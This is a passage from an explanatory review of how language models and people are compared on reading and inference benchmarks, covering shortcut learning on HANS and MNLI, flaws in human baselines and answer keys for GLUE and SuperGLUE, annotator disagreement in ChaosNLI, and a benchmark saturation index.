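The researchers also tried to find out what made Reddit and Amazon hard. Those questions needed world knowledge about twice as often as SQuAD's, and the types of answer differed slightly. But when the researchers reweighted each model's SQuAD results to match the new mix of answer types, the predicted loss on Reddit was only two or three points, while the actual loss was 14. Differences in sentence structure and in the reasoning required explained even less. The best of the models trained on six question-answering datasets did better on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone. Many of the others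 improved little or not at all, and even the best scored well below people.

### Unanswerable questions from outside SQuAD

SQuAD 2.0 added questions with no answer so that models would have to learn when to abstain. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested whether this ability carries over to much simpler text. They built 734 questions about when or where an event happened, each based on a single sentence. For example, they paired the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes" with the question "When was the arrest?" The sentence contains no date or time, so there is no plausible answer to highlight. Other questions are harder because the sentence contains a time or place that belongs to something else.

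The table shows F1 for a BERT-large that trained on SQuAD 2.0, and for one that trained on MNLI first.

| Questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI first |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| New, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 |
| New, unanswerable, nothing plausible in the sentence | 28.5 | 75.6 |
| New, unanswerable, with a plausible decoy | 20.8 | 46.4 |

BERT abstained on 78% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions but on only 28% of the new ones that should have been easiest. One likely reason is that Rajpurkar and colleagues required every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 to have a plausible but wrong answer in the passage, so BERT was trained on hardly any examples without one. The crowdworkers' unanswerable questions may also have had recognisable features. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites an earlier finding that such questions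 are generally easy to detect.

Training on MNLI helped because its "neutral" label means much the same as "the text doesn't say". When Sulem and colleagues merged that label with "follows", the score on the easiest questions rose only to 47.2, well short of 75.6. They report no human score, but most readers would find the questions easy.

### Predicting the label from the second sentence alone

Natural language inference is a judgement about how two sentences relate, so one sentence alone should not be enough to make it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It got 53.9% and 52.3% right on the two MNLI test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. It got 67.0% on SNLI, an older dataset that crowdworkers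 wrote in the same way from image captions.

The clues come from the quick methods that many crowdworkers used to write the three sentences for each original:

- For a sentence that follows, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or left out words from the original.
- For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a detail, so "because" and words like "tall" and "sad" are signs of this label.
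- For a contradiction, they used "no", "never" or "nobody". In SNLI, they also wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photo.

SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. They included an example in which a description of two dogs running through a field entails "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of the entailment label in the finished dataset.

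A classifier can exploit these clues, but that doesn't prove that better models depended on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test into easy pairs, which their classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 87.6 on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1 on the hard ones. They attributed most of the models' success to the easy pairs. Those pairs account for about 61% of the best model's correct answers, but they also make up 54% of the test. On the hard pairs the clues point to the wrong label, and the model still chose the right one almost two thirds of the time, so it must often have used both sentences.

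As with RoBERTa's 47% on RACE without the passages, the true floor for the test is much higher than chance. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict the labels of machine-written pairs from the second sentence alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) changes the training instead. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels can be predicted from the second sentence, which reduces a model's dependence on such clues without lowering its SNLI accuracy.

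### HANS: the same words, a different meaning

Some shortcuts do involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treat one sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words. This usually gives the right answer. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." But it doesn't follow from "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

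MNLI's training data does little to teach a model the difference. Among its 392,702 pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 in which the second sentence uses only words from the first and follows from it, but only 261 in which it uses only words from the first and doesn't follow. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that is missing from the second, so a model could learn to treat negation as an exception and still rely on word overlap elsewhere.

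To test for the shortcut, they generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates and called the set HANS. The second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half the pairs. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut. In the broadest, the second sentence can use words from the first in any order. In the other two, it is an unbroken stretch of the first sentence or a complete clause from it. The table shows the accuracy on HANS of a BERT-base model that scored 84% on MNLI.

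| Second sentence | Example of a pair that doesn't follow | BERT, pairs that follow | BERT, pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

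BERT's overall accuracy was about 55%, compared with 50% for always answering "follows". Its results were uneven within each row. For sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran", BERT recognised about half the time that the clause after "if" ("The artist slept") doesn't follow, but it never recognised that the other clause ("The actor ran") doesn't follow. It also got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Three older models had lower overall accuracy than BERT.

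People found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 for failing simple control questions. The crowdworkers who remained scored 75% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% on pairs where it doesn't, so unlike BERT, they weren't relying on word overlap to decide. Three linguists who didn't know the dataset averaged 97%.

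McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure mainly to the training data. An earlier study had found that the same pre-trained model is good at matching verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed. But nothing in MNLI showed how to use that information to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

They tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score didn't get worse. Because BERT might have memorised the templates, they also retrained it five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty templates and testing it on those six. On left-out pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, its accuracy averaged 56%, up from 12% with ordinary training. Where the second sentence does follow, accuracy fell from 97% to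 73%.

The extra training therefore weakened the shortcut, but part of the gain came from answering "doesn't follow" more often. Some individual results were also far from the average. BERT went from 0% to 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, even though these were left out of its extra training. When the passive sentences that do follow were left out instead, its score on them fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the only passive sentences in its extra training were ones that don't follow.

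### From brittle models to "no understanding"

The argument against the models is that a reader who understands English won't confuse Super Bowl XXXIII with Champ Bowl XXXIV, or conclude that the doctor paid the actor when the actor paid the doctor. The models made both mistakes, so, by this argument, their high scores must have come from something other than understanding.

People also misread sentences, so a low score on an altered test is not enough to show that a reader lacks understanding. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", for example, some people say that Jerry played the violin. But lapses like this don't explain the models' errors in the main experiments very well. Those errors were systematic and went in the direction that a shortcut would predict, whereas people's errors on HANS were spread evenly over both labels, and most of their errors with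 distracting sentences had nothing to do with those sentences.

A little extra training often fixed the failure. BERT learned to handle HANS from a modest number of examples, so the network was capable of the task, but its original training hadn't required it. This counts against any claim that such networks cannot learn to use word order. It doesn't justify the original scores, because the model that scored 84% on MNLI had not had the extra training. The extra training also sometimes taught a shortcut, as when BiDAF learned where the distracting sentence was and BERT learned to reject inferences involving passive sentences in general.

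Bowman's third reply is that researchers kept citing the failures of old models as evidence about new ones. The sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested all predate BERT, and XLNet-base made about half as many errors as the best of them on the distracting-sentence tests. In a random sample of ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Bowman helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, but he also co-wrote the study by Gururangan and colleagues, so he is a critic of benchmarks as well as a defender.

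This reply is a strong objection to claims about language models in general, but it doesn't show that the weaknesses had disappeared. A random distracting sentence still lowered XLNet-base's score by 12 points, more than three times the human loss, and the larger XLNet lost 13 points on Amazon reviews.

Bowman also warns against reading much into scores on questions that researchers chose because a model gets them wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a collection of its own mistakes, and similar models will do badly on it too. A careful person could also do badly on questions where annotators disagree. Bowman's warning applies partly to AddSent, which picks from up to five sentences the one each model handles worst, and to the hard MNLI pairs. It doesn't apply to Miller and colleagues' test sets or to HANS, whose templates came from a hypothesis about shortcuts rather than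 from BERT's errors.

The argument also doesn't establish how much of the benchmark score comes from shortcuts. The strict HANS shortcut applies only when every word of the second sentence appears in the first, which McCoy and colleagues found in about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs. BERT can't have reached 84% on MNLI that way, although looser versions of the shortcut may have helped on other pairs. Clues in the second sentence apply to far more of the test, but a simple classifier that uses only those clues reaches just 54%. The shortcuts in these studies explain some of the score, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

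What these results show about "understanding" also depends on what the word means. Bowman discusses a well-known argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. He accepts the argument for that definition but points out that it doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will do on text-only tasks. If "understanding" instead means handling new sentences as reliably as a competent reader does, the experiments show directly that BERT and the models before it fell well short, sometimes on very simple sentences, even though they scored close to or above people on the original tests.

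### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly tested general-purpose language models, which answer from a written prompt without fine-tuning on each benchmark. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task, and that robustness is not a separate ability.

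Nine models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, including SuperGLUE's BoolQ. Each question came in 24 versions, with changes such as different wording, different examples in the prompt or a meaningless string of characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, for instance, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were robust on 81% to 94% of the questions.

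Some of that relationship is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right can't often change its answer. But if errors were independent across versions, the figures would be much lower. A model that got each version right 96% of the time would get all 24 right on only 38% of the questions. The models' errors were concentrated on a few questions that were difficult for them in any wording.

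Accuracy didn't fully explain consistency. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test closed models.

Their result supports the reply that better models are less brittle, but only for changes that don't alter the meaning. The models in the HANS and distracting-sentence tests failed by giving the same answer when the meaning had changed. A model that answers "follows" to every HANS pair would be perfectly robust by this measure but wrong half the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not extend to changes of meaning or to deliberate attacks.

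Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and leading models of 2025 still lost accuracy. The table shows each model's average loss in points. The figure for each kind of change comes from the most damaging variant, so it is closer to a worst case than to typical use.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Rewording | Average of four kinds of change |
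|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 7.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't remove the problem. The larger Llama model's score fell half as much as the smaller one's, but in the Qwen family the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell more than the 4-billion one's. They limited GPT-5's reasoning to save computation, so it might have done better with more. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases, so a lead of a point or two on a clean benchmark may not persist on messier text.

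These results are compatible with those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Several of the six benchmarks, such as the graduate-level science test GPQA, are much harder than film reviews or BoolQ, and models are least stable on questions they can barely answer. Some of the instability may also come from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that for most of the models tested, rewording the instructions changed the label more often on texts that human annotators also disagreed on.

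BERT still relies on the word-overlap shortcut, as expected, since the model hasn't changed. In experiments for *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT-base with ordinary MNLI training correctly classified only 9.5% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence has the same words as the first in a different order but doesn't follow from it. When the researchers automatically identified likely shortcuts and gave them less weight in training, the figure rose to 54.3%, though it varied widely between runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "follows" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although only 50% do.

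HANS is also still a standard check for larger models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies it to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) treats accuracy on the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first as the main sign of whether a model depends on shortcuts.

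Some evidence suggests that overlap still matters to large language models that have not been fine-tuned. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models usually judged inferences involving metaphors more accurately when the two sentences were short and shared more words. This is weaker evidence than a HANS score, because paraphrasing a sentence can also make it harder in other ways. HANS keeps the words the same and changes only how they fit together, so a model that relies on overlap cannot get both kinds of pair right.

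## Did people and models take the same test?

Even when people and models answer the same questions, the conditions may differ. Some differences favour models, some favour people, and some only add noise.

The table compares how researchers obtained each human baseline. Many of the SuperGLUE details come from Declerck and colleagues, who audited SuperGLUE and SQuAD in 2023.

| Baseline | Who answered | Practice | Test items | How answers were combined | Pay |
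|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers | None reported | All 9,533 | One answer per question | $9 an hour |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers | None reported | All 8,862 | Majority of about 4.8 | $10.50 an hour |
| RACE, crowdworkers | Mechanical Turk "masters" | None reported | 500 | Two per question, apparently averaged | 14 to 20 cents a question |
| RACE, ceiling | The researchers | Not applicable | The same 500 | Share of questions judged sound | Not applicable |
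| GLUE (including RTE) | Crowdworkers on Hybrid | 20 examples, 65% needed | 500 per task, 145 for WNLI | Majority of 5 | $17 an hour |
| BoolQ, CB, COPA, WSC | Mechanical Turk workers | Up to 30 examples, median score needed | 100 per task, 146 for WSC | Majority of 5 | $23.75 an hour |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers | Not stated | 166 | Majority of 4 | Not stated |
| ReCoRD | Mechanical Turk workers with good records | Written guidelines | About 10,000 | One answer per question | $3.60 an hour |
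| WiC | Four people, none a lexicographer | Not stated | 350 | Average of individual scores | Not stated |

### Five votes or one

Suppose five people each get a yes-or-no question right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all five, exactly four or exactly three of them are right:

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.4437 + 0.3915 + 0.1382 = 0.9734

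The vote therefore scores 97.3%, 12.3 points more than its average member.

In practice, people's errors overlap, which shrinks the gain from voting. Suppose one question in ten is misleading, and each person has a 40% chance of getting it right, compared with 90% on the other questions. Individuals still average 85%, but the vote now scores 92.4%. On the misleading questions, voting lowers the score from 40% to 32%, because the majority usually picks the same wrong answer.

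Voting is much better at removing slips. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, monitored workers using sentence pairs that more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had labeled the same way. Even after practice, the average worker got about 8% of these easy pairs wrong. If such slips are independent, a majority vote of five workers gets only 0.5% wrong.

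A majority vote therefore favours people over a single model. The comparison is fairer against an ensemble, which also combines several imperfect predictions. The first systems to pass the human baselines on SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE were both ensembles, and both baselines used group votes. On SQuAD 1.1, the ensemble had the advantage because the human score came from one worker per question. Nangia and Bowman mention a similar case from SWAG, a benchmark about everyday situations, on which BERT outscored individual expert annotators. That result doesn't show how BERT would have done against several experts voting together.

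### Small samples, and one test that changed

Models usually answer a whole test set, while people often answer only a sample of it. If people get 92% of 500 items right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.024

or about 2.4 points either way. On BoolQ, where people scored 89% on 100 questions, the margin is about six points, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The five leading SuperGLUE systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored between 90.5 and 92.4 on BoolQ, all well inside that range.

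Declerck and colleagues call the mismatch between the test sets the most glaring problem with SuperGLUE. People answered only 3% of the BoolQ test, 17% of RTE and 40% of CB. But a random sample is as likely to raise the human score as to lower it, so the mismatch makes the comparison less precise without favouring people or models.

Scoring the model on the same sample wouldn't necessarily reduce the noise. Suppose people score 92 and a model scores 90 on the same 500 items, and the model also misses half of the items that people miss. The margin of error on the difference is then about 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 if the model's score comes from a very large test set. Having people answer more questions helps more, since 2,000 items would cut the 2.4 to 1.2.

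On one GLUE task, QNLI, people and later models took different tests. The organisers released a slightly revised test set after Nangia and Bowman had collected the human answers, and BERT-large scored 1.6 points higher on the new version. The human score of 91.2 still comes from the old one. If other models gained as much as BERT, the change added almost 0.2 points to their GLUE averages, and the first model to pass the human average did so by only 0.5 points.

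### Practice, effort and pay

Models had the advantage of more practice. A GLUE worker saw 20 labelled examples, while a model saw between 634 and 393,000. Workers were told when a task's labels were evenly balanced. Otherwise, they were told only that they needn't worry about choosing one label more often than another, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the proportions from its training data.

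People have had a lifetime of practice at reading, but BERT had also processed more than three billion words before it was given any benchmark question. Labelled examples mostly add knowledge of a dataset's conventions, which helps to explain why people did worst relative to BERT on the two paraphrase tasks.

Better-prepared people scored higher than crowdworkers, as the practised researchers did on SQuAD and the university students did on RACE. Neither comparison shows the effect of practice alone, because the groups also differed in education and motivation.

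Low effort is a problem in this kind of work. Nie and colleagues gave workers an entry test of five easy sentence pairs and turned away the roughly 40% who missed any. They later blocked another 14% for poor results on more easy pairs, some hidden among the real questions. The GLUE study's practice round was a much weaker filter.

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay, $3.60 an hour, may partly explain why models beat people on ReCoRD, and that MultiRC's unknown pay might explain an 18.2% human error rate. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is weak. MultiRC's human score of 81.8 is an F1, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't give an error rate. BoolQ's workers earned more than six times as much per hour as ReCoRD's but scored lower, 89.0 against 91.7, though the tasks differ too much for this to show that pay is unimportant. Testing the effect of pay would require paying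 two groups differently for the same questions.

Poor motivation lowers the human score and so favours models. The ceiling that Lai and colleagues published for RACE is unaffected by carelessness, but it doesn't measure how people performed on the test.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Declerck and colleagues also read through SuperGLUE's questions by hand and printed about 25 that they considered wrong or ambiguous. Some are plain mistakes:

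- A BoolQ passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the stored answer is yes.
- Another BoolQ passage explains how many substitutions a football team can make. The question is whether a player can be substituted twice, and the stored answer is again yes.
- A MultiRC passage gives an art collector's age at death as 81. The answer key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81".

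Other examples are less convincing. One RTE pair consists of "The girl was found in Drummondville" and "Drummondville contains the girl". Declerck and colleagues object that the first sentence doesn't give enough information to conclude the second, but the answer key also marks the second as not following from the first.

They also criticise CB for treating "I don't think they should abolish it" as a denial that "they should abolish it", arguing that not believing something doesn't make it false. But CB tests what a speaker is committed to, and someone who says this is normally committed to the view that they shouldn't abolish it. They add that the dataset's standard patterns are easy for machines to learn but confuse people. However, the crowdworkers scored 98.9% on CB, so the patterns can't have confused them much.

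Declerck and colleagues looked for bad examples, mainly in tasks with suspiciously low human scores, rather than checking a random sample, so their audit doesn't estimate how common the errors are. It proves that the answer keys contain errors, but not that the errors lowered human scores enough to change whether people or models scored higher.

Wrong answers in the answer key can favour the model if they follow a pattern. If the errors are random, as the one about the collector's age appears to be, a careful reader and an accurate model lose the same points. If the training data contains the same kind of error, the model has an advantage because it can learn to reproduce the error, while a person who has seen 20 examples probably can't.

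Declerck and colleagues cite GLUE results as evidence that models had learned such quirks, but the detailed results don't support this interpretation. On some tasks, systems scored lower on the items where all five crowdworkers agreed than on the full test, which would be odd if the systems were simply reading well. But BERT scored higher on the unanimous items in seven of the nine tasks. Its score fell on WNLI, where its entry gave the same answer to every pair. On STS-B, one of the two correlations rose and the other fell.

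Their evidence on WiC is more direct. At a language-technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged whether a word had the same meaning in two short contexts.

| Word | Contexts | WiC's label | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | A phone line that was dead / a dedicated line | Same | 11 | 14 |
| love | A mother's love / the theatre as a first love | Different | 9 | 16 |
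| work | Dough that doesn't work easily / work the phones | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | Fall asleep / fall to pieces | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | A picture of life in Poland / a picture of oneself | Different | 18 | 7 |
| take | Take sugar in coffee / take a reading | Different | 4 | 21 |

The participants' majority answer matched WiC's label on three of the six items. Individual answers matched it 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. Six items are too few to estimate the dataset's error rate, and nothing indicates that the organisers picked them at random. But the experiment shows that knowing English well isn't enough to answer some WiC questions, because the label depends on where a dictionary editor drew the line between two meanings.

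### Questions on which people disagree

Competent readers interpret some questions differently, so these questions have no wrong label to correct. Agreement varied across the four collections that make up GLUE's RTE task. Annotators agreed on 80%, 89.2%, 87.8% and 97.0% of the pairs, according to figures Nangia and Bowman collected from the original papers.

Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied such disagreements in 2019. They had 50 people judge each inference on a graded scale instead of choosing one of three labels, and collected about 19,840 judgements. According to Nie and colleagues' summary of the study, the disagreements were reproducible, whereas random carelessness would have produced a different pattern each time.

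Nie and colleagues then returned to the usual three labels to compare new votes with old ones. They took 1,599 pairs from MNLI's development set and 1,514 from SNLI's, using only pairs for which just three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority label. They collected 100 new labels for each pair and called the dataset ChaosNLI.

In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the first five annotators said that the second sentence follows from the first, but 93 of the 100 new workers said that it might or might not be true ("neutral"). In another pair, a person glides beneath a huge parachute, and the second sentence describes the person as "falling to safety". The new workers split 50 to 50 between "follows" and "neutral", so no single label can represent their judgement.

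Nie and colleagues relabelled only the contested pairs, and the majority label changed for 25% of those from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI. The MNLI changes still amount to 5.1% of its whole development set. That is more than the 1.1-point lead people had over XLNet on MNLI in October 2019, so a relabelling could increase that lead or remove it.

Nie and colleagues estimated human performance by having another 100 people label 200 of the pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often the new group's majority label matched each reference label, and the best model's result on all the contested pairs.

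| | MNLI, old label | MNLI, new label | SNLI, old label | SNLI, new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of 100 people | 66.0 | 86.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4 | 63.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

RoBERTa scores 1.4 points above the people on MNLI's old labels but 22.5 points below them on the new ones. Only the 1.4-point lead is well within the sampling error. A leaderboard that used only the contested pairs and the old labels could have shown RoBERTa surpassing a vote of 100 people, even though it was much worse than they were at identifying what most people think.

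A model can score above people when the stored answer is itself a human vote. For example, suppose 60% of readers choose answer A and 40% choose B, and the stored answer is the majority choice of five readers. The stored answer is then A on 68.3% of such questions.

- One new reader matches the stored answer 53.7% of the time.
- A new majority of five matches it 56.7% of the time, because both votes can go either way.
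- A model that always predicts A matches it 68.3% of the time.

The model scores 11.6 points higher than the new group without being any better at reading than the people in it. It only has to predict the more popular answer consistently, which it can learn well from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

A model can therefore outscore people on such a test by making fewer mistakes on clear questions or by better guessing the recorded vote on unclear ones. In ChaosNLI, the models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the clearest pairs to around 50% as agreement declined. On MNLI items where all five GLUE workers agreed, BERT scored 96.4 and people 98.5, although the gap was wider on text from unfamiliar sources, where BERT scored 90.8 and people 99.2. Nie and colleagues concluded that most of the models' remaining common errors were on pairs with low agreement, and questioned whether improving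 on them was worthwhile.

They proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the full range of human answers instead of scoring a single label. If p is the share of people who chose each label and q is the model's probability for each, the difference is

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where m = ½(p + q)

Here KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ), which measures how far p is from the average m. The result, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. On MNLI, the two groups of 100 people were 0.07 apart. Every model was at least 0.305 from the human answers, slightly farther than if it had given all three labels equal probability (0.302). The models did better on SNLI, where the best was about 0.22 from the human answers, compared with 0.38 for equal probabilities. People were still much closer to each other, at 0.06.

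The result is not surprising, because the models had trained on single labels and were not rewarded for reproducing a 50–50 split. It still shows a difference between people and models that accuracy scores did not capture. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was the least accurate model on MNLI but came closest to the human answers by one of the study's two measures.

### What a better comparison would require

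Declerck and colleagues recommend changing both the tests and how researchers report human scores. They want separate source documents for training and testing, a balance of easy and hard items, and occasional new test sets. They also want the people who take the tests to get proper training and better pay, to match the effort that goes into tuning a system. Finally, they recommend that human judges assess the aspects of language use that an automatic score can't measure.

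For the human baseline itself, they want a published account of how many people took part, their background, languages and pay, the guidelines they followed and how their answers were combined. They also ask for every individual answer, which would let other researchers recalculate a baseline under a different rule, such as counting tied votes on SQuAD 2.0 as "no answer" instead of a highlighted phrase.

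Finally, they ask for explanations from both people and systems. Asking annotators for reasons could make them more careful and help identify ambiguous items. A system's explanations are harder to use because, as Declerck and colleagues acknowledge, they may not reflect how it reached its answer. This recommendation is more about what it means to understand a text than about whether two scores are comparable.

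Their audit also shows how easily the choice of baseline goes unnoticed. They report that the best system on RACE leads people by almost 20 points, but the lead is that large only against the crowdworkers' score, not against the ceiling.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between models and people. They also drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

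McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) draw on that review in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They cite its findings that samples are often too small, that some reports claim a model is above the human average without defining whose average, and that researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money.

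STREAM asks a report with a human baseline to include:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty;
- any differences between the human test and the model's test;
- the time allowed, the time people actually took, and the tools they could use;
- how the researchers motivated them, and any signs of poor effort.

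If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and give readers something else to compare the score with.

The GLUE baseline would satisfy much of this list. Nangia and Bowman describe the platform, the practice and the pay, and they published the instructions. But their paper doesn't give the number of workers or any margin of error.

A low human score made models look more impressive on GLUE. In the tests of dangerous knowledge that STREAM covers, it can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

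Developers' reports from spring 2025 fell short of the standard, which had not yet been published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others.

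One of those comparisons again used unequal tests. On a test about fixing problems in virology experiments, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% in the harder format, so an expert score from the harder format is a poor baseline for a model that took the easier one.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that researchers have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms. They built a system that gathers the information automatically from published sources. For the median benchmark among the 635 they covered, the system found only 10.7% of the details their framework calls for, which include much more than human baselines.

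### The case for a rough baseline

A human baseline can be useful without being precise. Wang and colleagues included human scores in SuperGLUE to verify that a strong BERT system left substantial headroom. The gap at launch was 18.3 points, so an error of three or four points in the human average would not have changed the conclusion. The same applies to RACE, where the best model at launch scored about 30 points below even the careless crowdworkers.

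Rough baselines are also cheap. Nie and colleagues paid up to five cents per label. At that price, a five-person vote on 500 items would cost about $125, and 100 labels per item would cost $2,500, excluding worker screening. A designer choosing among 30 proposed tasks can reasonably start with the five-person vote and spend more on the tasks they keep.

A baseline that is too low can even help for this purpose. If the GLUE baseline is as conservative as Nangia and Bowman believed, designers could rely on at least 6.6 points of headroom, the gap between BERT and the crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman judged even this gap small, given how quickly models were improving, and helped build SuperGLUE as a harder test.

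The same reasoning doesn't work once a model has passed the baseline. If 87.1 is a low estimate of what people can do, a model that scores 87.6 may still be behind them, and a more careful human test is needed to find out. Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but wrote that without properly designed experiments they couldn't claim that people were still better either.

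## How saturation is measured, and where these benchmarks stand now

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to separate statistically, whether or not the models have passed the human baseline. They calculated a saturation index for 60 benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and RACE.

### Why the definition ignores human scores

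Human baselines are often missing, and researchers measure them inconsistently. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that models at human level can still be told apart by their scores. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, an ensemble passed the human baseline in March 2019, and the best exact match (EM) score then rose another 3.8 points in just over two years.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated if the top models score about the same as each other but well below the ceiling. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of a test where a new kind of model can end the stagnation.

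The distinction is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling is. The study uses the best observed score as a stand-in, so the leading model is always at the "ceiling", and the index measures only how close together the top scores are. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 out of 1, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but the index alone isn't enough to show that progress has stalled.

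### From five scores to one index

The index uses the five best scores on a benchmark, written as fractions. Using fewer scores makes the result less stable, and using more starts to include outdated models. The calculation has four steps, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ is the fifth best.

1. Estimate how much each score would vary with a different sample of questions: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / m), where m is the effective number of questions.
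2. Combine the two standard errors: SE(difference) = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
3. Divide the gap between the scores by that figure: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(difference).
4. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1: S = exp(−R²).

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and anything less "very low".

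The effective number of questions, m, is by default √n, where n is the actual number. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. Taking the square root reduces the influence of size, but it also discards most of the precision that a large test gains from its extra questions.

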